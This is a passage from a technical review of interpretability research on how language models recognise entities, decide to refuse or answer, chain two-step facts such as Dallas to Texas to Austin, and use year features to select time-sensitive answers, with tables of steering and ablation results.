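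A base model only continues text, and the training that turns it into a chat model encourages such refusals. To refuse to answer about Batkin but not about Jordan, the model needs some signal of whether it recognises a name. Some features in sparse dictionaries appear to carry this signal.

### Finding the features

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for these features using 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database. They had Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B complete statements about attributes such as a movie's director ("The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by"), a player's birthplace, a city's population or a song's album. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

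They then ran public SAEs on the residual stream at the subject token and measured the share of known and unknown entities on which each feature $j$ was active. The difference is the feature's separation score:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that fires on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would have a known score of 0.7. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so a feature that scores 0.5 on every type ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

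In Gemma-2-2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off, and the features that worked for all four types were in the middle layers. The best feature for known entities is at layer 13, and the best for unknown entities is at layer 15. The unknown-entity feature fires on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B contain similar features in the middle layers.

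As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 76% |

The features respond in the right direction, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the new songs.

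The features might only reflect how predictable a token is, since the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given the token. The features could still track how common a name is in the training data. A model usually gets more facts right about common names, so the definition of "known" can't separate frequency from knowledge.

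### Effects on refusal and attention

The SAEs were trained on the base models, but their features also affected the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about unknown entities of each type and counted refusals. They steered the model at the subject token and at the tokens that end the user's message. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, while the known-entity feature made it refuse slightly less than usual. The model normally declined to give Wilson Brown's date of birth, but with the known-entity feature raised it described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. It declined to say where LeBron James was born when the unknown-entity feature was raised.

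In another test, Ferrando and colleagues changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply. The results for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals. They suggest that chat training reuses a signal the base model already had.

The base model may use this signal to control attention. Some heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B extract attributes from the subject. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more to the subject token when the entity is known. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to known names, and raising the known-entity feature increased their attention to unknown names.

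Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes with the effects of ten random SAE features. The known-entity feature increased average attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and more than seven did in Llama. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention more than nine of the ten did in Gemma-2-2B, and more than all ten did in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced attention more than only one random feature did, but the second-best unknown-entity feature reduced it more than nine did.

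### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the start of Haiku's apology about Batkin. On one path, sport features activate features that promote the names of sports. A competing path goes through a group of "can't answer" features, which fire when an assistant says that it lacks information or disputes the premise of a question. The second path outweighs the first, so Haiku apologizes instead of naming a sport.

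The "can't answer" features receive input from features active on chat prompts in general, so refusal appears to be the default. A group of unfamiliar-name features adds to this input. This group also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears, since its inputs are the tokens of the name and a generic feature for first names.

On the same question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for Jordan activated a group of features for known entities and known answers, which in turn inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity group on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the group on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

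### Why a graph can miss inhibition

An attribution graph traced back from "basketball" would leave out this mechanism. A "can't answer" feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges, so the graph doesn't show that the known-entity features suppressed it, even though the model might have refused to answer if they hadn't.

A toy circuit illustrates the problem. Let $k$ be the activation of a known-entity feature, $u$ that of an unfamiliar-name feature and $c$ that of a "can't answer" feature:

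$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 2k), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 + u - 2k)$$

The 2 at the start of the first formula comes from the tokens of the name, and the 3 comes from the chat format.

| Prompt | $k$ | $u$ | Input to "can't answer" | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 2 | 3 + 2 − 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Jordan | 4 | 0 | 3 + 0 − 8 = −5 | 0 |
| Karpathy | 2 | 0 | 3 + 0 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| Karpathy, with $k$ reduced to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 3 |

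Comparing two prompts avoids this problem. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so a researcher can identify them in its graph and then calculate the edges into the same features on the Jordan prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied, so they can be calculated even if the feature's final value is zero. In the toy circuit, they are +3 from the chat format and −8 from the known-entity feature.

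The method depends on finding a suitable second prompt. It also freezes attention patterns, so it would miss the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found.

### A familiar name without the fact

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

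On the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and the known-answer features were not. On the Karpathy prompt, several known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. Substantially suppressing these known-entity and known-answer features made the inhibited features more active and eventually led Haiku to refuse.

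Haiku probably recognised Karpathy's name, which prevented a refusal, and then guessed from what it had learned about his field. In the toy circuit, too, half of Jordan's level of recognition is enough to turn off the "can't answer" feature, whether or not the model can retrieve a paper. A feature labelled "known answer" can therefore be active when the model can't retrieve the answer.

### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

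Some of the experiments on Haiku did not fit the proposed circuit. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt alone did not cause a refusal. The toy circuit could explain this, because the known-entity feature is still active and setting $u$ to 2 for Jordan raises the input to "can't answer" only from −5 to −3. But Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions much stronger than the features' activity on the original prompts, and they conclude that they had probably identified only part of the mechanism.

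Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the same weakness in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues. They first confirmed that the two Gemma-2-2B features separate known from unknown entities. Given one known and one unknown entity, the known-entity feature ranks them correctly 87% of the time and the unknown-entity feature 75%, where chance is 50%. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. The original method, which counts refusals by searching for set phrases, gave 92% for the same steered answers, so the counting method accounts for some of the near-total refusal in the first study.

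Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values at the subject token alone, on 400 new questions:

| Setting | Feature's value | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| Near the top of its normal range | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| The level that published steering reaches | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The feature's highest value on the unedited questions was 31.7, and the published steering pushed it to nearly four times that. When steering kept the feature within its normal range, the change in refusals was too small to distinguish from zero.

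The known-entity feature did no better in a test with two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one improved accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole vector at the subject token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value recovered none. The feature therefore carries little or none of the content in the vector that helps the model answer.

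Swaps between matched known and unknown entities gave a similar result. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from an unknown entity to a known one reproduced 12% of the normal difference in refusals, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Copying the values in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the difference, respectively. None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

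These results weaken the case for the two individual features more than the case for a recognition signal. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the vectors for known and unknown entities, which can combine many features. Copying a known entity's value along this direction into unknown-entity prompts removed 61% of the difference in refusals in Gemma. Copying an unknown entity's value into known-entity prompts reproduced 89% of the difference in Llama. The first test had little effect in Llama, perhaps because other tokens or layers carry the same information. Feature splitting would explain why one SAE feature captures so little of this signal. Che and Li cite a replication on Qwen in which ablating several features together increased hallucination, but steering one feature did not make the model's confidence more accurate.

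This objection may apply less to the finding about attention, because Ferrando and colleagues used a weaker intervention when they compared against random features. By Che and Li's measurements, steering at that strength adds about 28 to the unknown-entity feature in Gemma-2-2B, which is close to the top of its normal range.

Other attempts to control refusal have had mixed results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" One SAE feature at layer 22 fired on 88% of the fake entities and no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change refusals. Layer 22 comes after the attribute heads in layers 18 and 20, so a change there could not affect them. A direction built from the average difference between prompts about fake and real entities separated the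 two perfectly, but steering along it reduced refusals when it should have increased them.

By contrast, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which adapts the approach to Polish, reports strong control over refusals in both directions. Pushing unknown and invented names towards "familiar" reduced refusals from 73% to zero, and in another test, pushing the opposite way raised them from 24% to 100%. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and instead garbled the output. Disturbing the model therefore does not by itself explain the effect, though pushing in other meaningful directions might also produce it.

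### Familiarity is not the same as knowledge

The Karpathy case suggests that the features track familiarity, and larger studies suggest the same. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each category. A linear probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly at every model size. The accuracy of the models' answers depended much more on size. By a strict standard, the smallest model answered consistently and correctly for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. By a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33. Among the famous athletes, the probe was much less reliable at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

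These models also almost never refused. An audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, found two refusals and one hedged answer. So a model can have a clear familiarity signal without using it to decide whether to answer, which supports the view that the link between this signal and refusal depends on chat training.

The signal also varies among real entities. Galeone and colleagues found that the output of a single attention head in layer 9 separated common real entities from obscure ones almost as well as it separated real entities from fake ones. The signal could reflect how often a name appeared in training, how many facts the model learned about the entity, or both. None of these studies varies one while holding the other fixed.

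*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) shows why recognition is a poor safeguard for famous subjects. It separates correct answers from errors that draw on real associations with the subject, as in the Karpathy case, and from errors that do not. It measures popularity by Wikipedia page views.

| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
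| Wrong, but based on associations with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, with no such basis | 94% | 34% |

Errors based on real associations make up about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects but 29% for the most popular. A feature that detects only familiarity would not catch these errors.

Models have some information about whether a particular answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that fires just before the answer begins. In ordinary text, it responds to words such as "unknown" and "not disclosed". When a wrong answer was compared with a correct one, the feature fired more strongly before the wrong answer 73% of the time.

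*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether such signals merely predict refusal. In a Llama model, a probe on internal activity beat the best prediction from the prompt's text by 24.9 percentage points when refusals counted as failures. Excluding refusals reduced the advantage only to 20.8 points, so most of the signal was about whether answers were correct. But in Qwen3, refusal appeared to explain the signal.

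### What recognition adds to a lookup

A lookup alone can explain "Pickleball", but not the apology. The apology requires a signal about the name itself, separate from any attribute, that later layers can use to determine whether the model answers. The claim about early MLP layers still stands, but the claim about attention needs refining, because how much information attention moves from the subject seems to depend on whether the model recognises the name as well as on the attribute requested in the prompt.

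The signal could be a by-product of the lookup. In Gemma-2-2B, separation scores peak around layer 9, close to the end of the range in which disabling MLP layers harms recall most. On this view, retrieving any attribute would make a name count as known. Haiku could then treat Karpathy as known because it had retrieved "deep learning", even though it had retrieved none of his papers.

But some of the signal is available before any lookup. Galeone and colleagues could tell fake entities and real ones apart with 83% accuracy using only the length of the name token's input vector, although names like "Norlandia" may make this unusually easy. Disabling the early MLP layers at the subject token would help separate the two explanations. If recognition depends on the lookup, this should remove the known-entity signal along with the attributes.

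## Dallas, Texas and Austin: recall in two steps

Recalling Michael Jordan's sport takes one step, from his name to a fact about him. Completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, which links the two steps but isn't named in the prompt.

If the MLP-centred picture is right, MLP layers should add "Texas" at the "Dallas" token. It is less clear where the model would look up the capital of Texas, because the picture places each lookup at the last token of the subject's name, and "Texas" isn't in the prompt. The model might also skip Texas, either because it memorised a similar sentence or because it associates Dallas with Austin.

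### The graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for this answer with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, and grouped the features into supernodes. The graph has four main parts:

- Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features related to Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general.
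- The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin" features.
- A shortcut runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

The graph thus contains both two-step recall and a one-step association. Its last stage resembles the Jordan graph, with Texas in place of the person and "say a capital" in place of "say a sport".

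The shortcut may reflect a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since both are large cities in Texas and often appear in the same texts. Feature absorption could also create the same edge. If the direction of a "Dallas" feature includes a component for Texas, later layers may be using that component even though the graph attributes the effect to Dallas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph in Haiku itself by reversing one group at a time. They had fixed the groups and labels beforehand.

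- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named the capitals of other states.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals.

The word "capital" comes before "Dallas", so the Texas features could have depended on the request for a capital, but they mostly did not.

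The new answers are better evidence than the loss of "Austin", because almost any large disturbance can remove an answer, but random ones rarely produce a particular new answer. In similar experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo found that interventions on random features removed the original capital 83% of the time, compared with 93% for features with relevant labels.

### Replacing Texas with other places

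To test the Texas step more directly, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated features for another place, which they had found on a similar prompt.

| Prompt that supplied the features | Place that replaced Texas | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
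| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain these answers. The later layers can evidently find the capital of whichever place replaces Texas, including an empire that no longer exists.

The swaps that needed stronger injections all involved places that are not US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt. This may be because the prompt still contains the word "state", which supports features for Texas or California but not for China.

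### The same two routes in Gemma-2-2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model. They found Texas features on the Dallas prompt and California features on the Oakland prompt. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the "Dallas" token and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

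Gemma also has a shortcut. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes a graph for the reworded prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features become active before "say Austin" features, but other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, separately reversed two groups in the Gemma graph. With the "capital" group reversed, the model answered "Texas", completing only the first step. With the Texas group reversed, it answered "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of New York. Both answers are what one would expect if the model combines a place with a request for a capital.

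### One hundred questions about capitals

Haiku's Dallas graph is an example selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. We therefore need a larger set of questions to find out how often a bridge entity appears.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions of the same form, 50 about US states (such as the capital of the state containing Birmingham) and 50 about other countries (such as the capital of the country containing Munich). For each question, they built an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders and kept the most influential features, usually 40 to 80.

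A language model, GPT-5 mini, then described and grouped the features, which researchers usually do by hand. It based each description on five texts that activate the feature and on the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest, and finally merged or removed groups. Patel and colleagues counted the bridge entity as recovered if a group's name matched the state or country. They corrected matching errors by hand, for example when a group was called "Portuguese" instead of "Portugal".

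The bridge entity was recovered on 97 of the 100 questions. On two of the other three, the graph contained features for the entity, but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. On the last, the pruned graph contained no such features, although pruning might have removed weaker ones.

The figure of 97 may overstate how often the features represent a middle step. A group called "say Texas" also counted, although "Texas" is itself a plausible next word, with a probability of 4.1% in the replication by Hanna and colleagues. For Cancún, the bridge entity is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so a "Mexico" feature may represent the answer. GPT-5 mini was instructed to name groups from the feature descriptions, but its input also included the prompt and the model's three most likely next words, which could have influenced its labels.

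Patel and colleagues also changed the strength of the groups they had recovered. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised the probability. This was also true on questions that Gemma got wrong, where the model represented the right state or country but did not output its capital. Representing the bridge entity therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. Patel and colleagues repeated the grouping with raw neurons, which *ADAG* (2026) also uses to trace the Dallas question.

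### Sorting features with probe prompts

Descriptions based on general text can miss what a feature does on a particular prompt. For example, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma fires on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for that word. Birardi and Paulo test features like this on four or five "probe prompts", which a language model writes to resemble the original. On these prompts, the feature also fires on "the" and "as", and it responds most strongly just before the word "capital", so it is labeled "say capital".

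Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a single word, detecting several related words, firing diffusely across the prompt, or promoting a word that comes later. Features with the same role and name form a group. On the Dallas prompt, this procedure put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin".

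Birardi and Paulo compared this automatic grouping with a public, human-made one, which has 21 features in five groups. With only grouped features counted, the automatic grouping scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, while the human-made one scored 0.70 and 0.30. These scores are not a fair test of the labels, because the automatic grouping has over 20 times as many features, and a larger grouping will usually cover more influence.

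The swaps are a better test. For each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo took a prompt about a city in that state, suppressed the state's features and amplified features from the Dallas prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". Dallas was always the target because it was the only prompt with a human-made grouping. The suppressed features always came from the automatic procedure, so only the amplified features differed between conditions.

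| Source of the amplified features | States redirected to Austin, out of 49 | Average number of features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human grouping | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| Human grouping with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The two groupings did about equally well, but the human one needed far fewer features. Both totals use a lenient standard, because a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. Individual attempts succeeded 30% of the time with probe prompting and 26% with the human grouping. The shuffled control had the same range of attempts and never succeeded, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the result. The comparison with the most influential features is less fair, because that condition could vary only the strength, not the combination of groups.

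These swaps left attention free to respond, so their success can't be a product of frozen attention patterns.

The earlier results for all pairs of states, and for books, products and paintings, counted the best combination of features for each pair. Birardi and Paulo also tested each kind of feature separately. The table below gives the success rate for swapping only the features for the name in the prompt, only those for the bridge entity, only those for the answer, or a combination.

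| Question | Name only | Bridge only | Answer only | Bridge and answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → state → capital | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% |
| Character → book → author | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| Product → company → founder | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Painting → painter → first name | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

For books, swapping the bridge entity worked far better than swapping the answer's own features, but it worked less well for products and paintings. The painting question is a poor test of a middle step because the painter's name already contains the answer.

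Adding features for the name usually made the swap worse. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect Minnesota to Florida with all three kinds of feature, the model began its answer with "Beach" instead of "Tallahassee". Other failures suggest that some bridge groups are not specific enough. A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" group may have contained features for cities in Kansas rather than for the state.

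### Represented, used, and the main route

Three claims about a bridge entity such as Texas are easy to confuse. The model may represent Texas without using it to produce the answer, perhaps because it retrieves the state of every city in the prompt. It may use Texas but rely mainly on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Or it may reach the answer mainly through Texas.

The 97 recovered bridge entities are mostly evidence that the model represents them. Pruning adds only weak evidence that the model uses them, because it selects features by their calculated influence in the graph.

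The best evidence that models use the bridge entity comes from the interventions by Patel and colleagues. Setting features to zero or doubling them changes the model much less than multiplying them by −4 or 10, so the result is less likely to depend on a route the model doesn't normally use. The swaps add evidence that the content of the bridge entity matters. For states, swapping the bridge entity alone redirected 24.1% of answers, without using features labelled for the target capital.

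The human grouping of the Dallas graph supports the same conclusion. The five groups that Hanna and colleagues published are for "capital", "state", Texas, prepositions before place names, and capital cities in general, and none is specific to Austin. The swaps that used this grouping probably worked mainly through the Texas features, although the graph also has three ungrouped features at the final token, and at least one of them might promote "Austin".

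It is harder to establish whether the model reaches "Austin" mainly through Texas, and a strong swap can be especially misleading. Suppose two hypothetical models each give "Austin" a score of 6. The path through Texas contributes 5 and the shortcut 1 in the first model, and the reverse in the second. Suppose also that, in each model, California features would contribute as much to "Sacramento" as Texas features do to "Austin".

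| Intervention | Texas 5, shortcut 1 | Texas 1, shortcut 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 6 | Austin 6 |
| Texas set to zero | Austin 1 | Austin 5 |
| Texas set to zero, California at normal strength | Austin 1, Sacramento 5 | Austin 5, Sacramento 1 |
| Texas at −4 times, California at 10 times | Austin −19, Sacramento 50 | Austin 1, Sacramento 10 |

At the strengths Hanna and colleagues used, both models answer "Sacramento", even though one normally relies on the shortcut. At normal strength, only the model that relies on Texas changes its answer. The successful swap in Gemma is therefore good evidence that the model can use the bridge entity, but weak evidence about how much it normally does.

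Lin's result is similarly limited because it does not measure the shortcut on its own. After Lin reversed the Texas features, the shortcut was not strong enough to keep "Austin" in first place, but the reversed features may also have directly suppressed "Austin". In Haiku, inhibiting the Dallas features weakens both routes because both start there.

Swapping a city's name features redirected only 8.3% of answers, but this may not count against the shortcut. The swap should have redirected more answers whether the model goes directly from city to capital or through the state, because both routes start from the city's features. The low rate could therefore mean that the "city" groups missed much of what the model uses to recognise a city. None of these experiments removes the shortcut while leaving the path through Texas intact. They show that the bridge entity is part of the computation in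 many cases, but not how much it contributes compared with the shortcut.

### Where Texas becomes Austin

The lookup from Dallas to Texas fits the MLP-centred picture well. In the Gemma graph that Hanna and colleagues published, all six features in the Texas group are active at "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20. The features for capital cities are active at the final "is". One of the Texas features is also active there, so some information about Texas evidently reaches the end of the prompt.

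This arrangement suggests that the model combines Texas with the request for a capital at the final token, where it may not need a separate stored entry for the capital of Texas. If the Texas features promote many words connected with Texas, and the "say a capital" features promote many capitals, adding the two could be enough to put "Austin" ahead. This would resemble how the model combines Jordan's attributes with the names of sports. The "say Austin" features in Haiku look more like a second lookup, because the Texas and "say a capital" groups activate them together. Haiku's graph contains both the direct contributions and the path through "say Austin", so the model may use both.

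The Sacramento swap in Gemma also suggests at what depth the model recalls the capital. Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21 of the model's 26, which prevented the MLP layers in that range from responding to California. "Sacramento" must therefore have come from later layers, from attention heads, or directly from what the California features write. It did not need a fresh lookup in the early and middle MLP layers, where one would be expected on the MLP-centred account. The injection was unusually strong, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary prompts.

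Part of the second step could still happen at "Dallas". Texas features appear there as early as layer 4, which leaves many layers for another lookup. Birardi and Paulo also found a group of features for Austin, separate from "say Austin", although the prompt never mentions the city. If those features are active at "Dallas", the model may retrieve Austin there as one of many things connected with Texas.

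In the reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model reads "Dallas" before "capital", so such an early lookup at "Dallas" can't select the capital from the other facts about Texas. It could retrieve Austin only along with other possible answers, such as the state's largest city or its governor. The model has to select Austin later, once it has read "capital".

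## Facts that change with the year: how a date selects an answer

In the Dallas prompt, the word "capital" selects one fact about Texas from many. For some facts, a subject and a relation don't determine a single answer. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several true completions, and a date such as "in 2010" or "in 2020" determines whether Real Madrid or Juventus is correct. The MLP-centred account gives the date no obvious role. It explains how a subject's attributes reach the end of the prompt, but not how the model chooses between two attributes that both fit the relation.

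The model might recall every candidate answer and then discard some. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found a process like this for questions with several right answers, such as listing the cities of a country. The models promoted all the answers and then suppressed the ones they had already given. A date is harder to use this way because it doesn't name the answers it rules out.

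### Finding the features for a year

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, looked for MLP features that respond to dates. They used per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. Their dataset, ChronosAlign, has about 26,000 questions drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia, with answers for the years 2010 to 2025. The main experiments cover 2020 to 2024. Each question comes in three forms:

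- Dated: "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?"
- Recent: the same question with "recently" in place of the year.
- Undated: the same question with neither.

For sport, politics and culture, they sampled up to 20 dated questions that the model answered with high confidence, and built an attribution graph for each. A graph had about 17,000 nodes. They kept only the features active on the tokens of the year and compared the graphs. If $N_i$ is the set of features left in graph $i$, then

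$$C_y = \bigcap_{\mathrm{year}(i) = y} N_i, \qquad C_t = \bigcap_i N_i$$

The set $C_y$ contains the features that occur in every graph for year $y$, and $C_t$ those that occur in every graph for every year. Suppose the two graphs for 2021 contain features {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, and the two for 2022 contain {a, c, e} and {a, e}. Feature a is common to all years, b is specific to 2021 and e to 2022. Features c and d are in neither group, because neither occurs in both graphs for the same year. The rule excludes most accidental matches, but it would also exclude a "2022" feature that had split into one version for sport and another for politics.

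In Gemma, all five years shared 31 features, mostly in layers 4 to 7 of 26. Their labels include "years starting with the number 20". All five years begin with "202", so a feature for those digits would also count as shared. Each year also had about 40 features specific to that year, from layer 4 upwards. Some of their labels don't mention dates, such as those for the coronavirus pandemic (layer 7) and for stock markets and economic indicators (layer 14).

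To test these features, Govindan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 list people, places and events typical of each year from 2015 to 2024. In Gemma, the late features fired most on items from one or two neighbouring years and did not fire on text unrelated to any period. The pattern was much less clear in Llama's features.

### Removing the date from questions about 2022

Govindan and colleagues then changed the features' activations on every token except the last two. The new activation was

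$$z' = m(a + z)$$

with $m = -2$ and $a = 1$ for Gemma. A feature with an activation of 3 goes to −8, and by the same formula an inactive one goes to −2. They call this ablation, but it is much more forceful than setting a feature to zero.

They used 100 questions that had played no part in finding the features, and took two measurements. The F1 score is the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the expected answer, with 1 for a perfect match. The other measure is the probability of the answer to the "recent" question minus that of the answer to the dated one. It is negative when the model prefers the dated answer. The results for dated questions about 2022 in Gemma were:

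| Features changed | F1 | Recent minus dated answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | −0.051 |
| 31 common to all years | 0.302 | +0.045 |
| The five most important of these | 0.620 | +0.003 |
| Late year features, layer 12 onwards | 0.525 | +0.013 |
| 31 random features | 0.813 | −0.047 |

Changing the common features reversed the model's preference, while changing random ones hardly affected it. But the model did not simply fall back on the recent answer. The dated answer lost 0.140 in probability and the recent answer lost 0.044 (the paper calls these changes "logit differences"), which accounts for the new gap:

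$$-0.051 - 0.044 + 0.140 = +0.045$$

Without intervention, the model scored 0.425 on the "recent" form of the question and 0.390 on the undated form. The score of 0.302 is lower than both, so the intervention removed more than the date. Govindan and colleagues report that answers from other years between 2010 and 2024 became more likely. Perhaps the model still recalled several candidates but could no longer choose between them. Changing the late features damaged the answers less and still reversed the preference, so the model seems to use year features in the middle layers as well as the early ones.

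The control with random features worked only in Gemma. In Qwen, changing random features lowered the F1 score for 2022 from 0.887 to 0.383, slightly more than changing the common year features did (0.395). In Llama, it lowered the score to 0.002, too large a drop for a useful comparison. Changing the year features also lowered Qwen's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.515 to 0.310, while Gemma's score did not fall. The evidence that these features specifically affect dates therefore comes only from Gemma, a small model.

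### Adding a date to a question without one

To test the reverse by steering, Govindan and colleagues took the "recent" form of each question and amplified the features for a chosen year, with $m = 5$ and $a = 1$. For 2022, Gemma's F1 score rose from 0.020 to 0.151, compared with 0.416 when the question named the year. Steering therefore gave about a third of the improvement that naming the year gave. For the other years, the share ranged from 18% to 59%. The gap between the recent and the dated answer shrank from 0.069 to 0.013. In Qwen and Llama, steering towards 2022 did not improve the F1 score.

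They also tried weaker steering, setting Gemma's late year features to their average activation for 2022. This scored 0.142, nearly as high, so the partial success does not depend on extreme activations. They suggest that steering falls short because the question still contains the word "recently" and because the method doesn't control how attention uses the added date.

An earlier experiment by the same team also points to attention. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) asked Llama 2 models to name a country's current head of government. They took the activations that a bare year such as "2015" produces, multiplied them by four and added them to the first tokens of the question. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score for 2015 rose from 28.9 to 54.4 out of 100, about the same as when the question named the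 year (53.2). Adding the activations worked in layers 4 to 14 of 32 and had little effect in later layers. Because they are added at the start of the question, attention has to move them to where the model produces the answer, and by the later layers it may be too late.

### The heads that respond to dates

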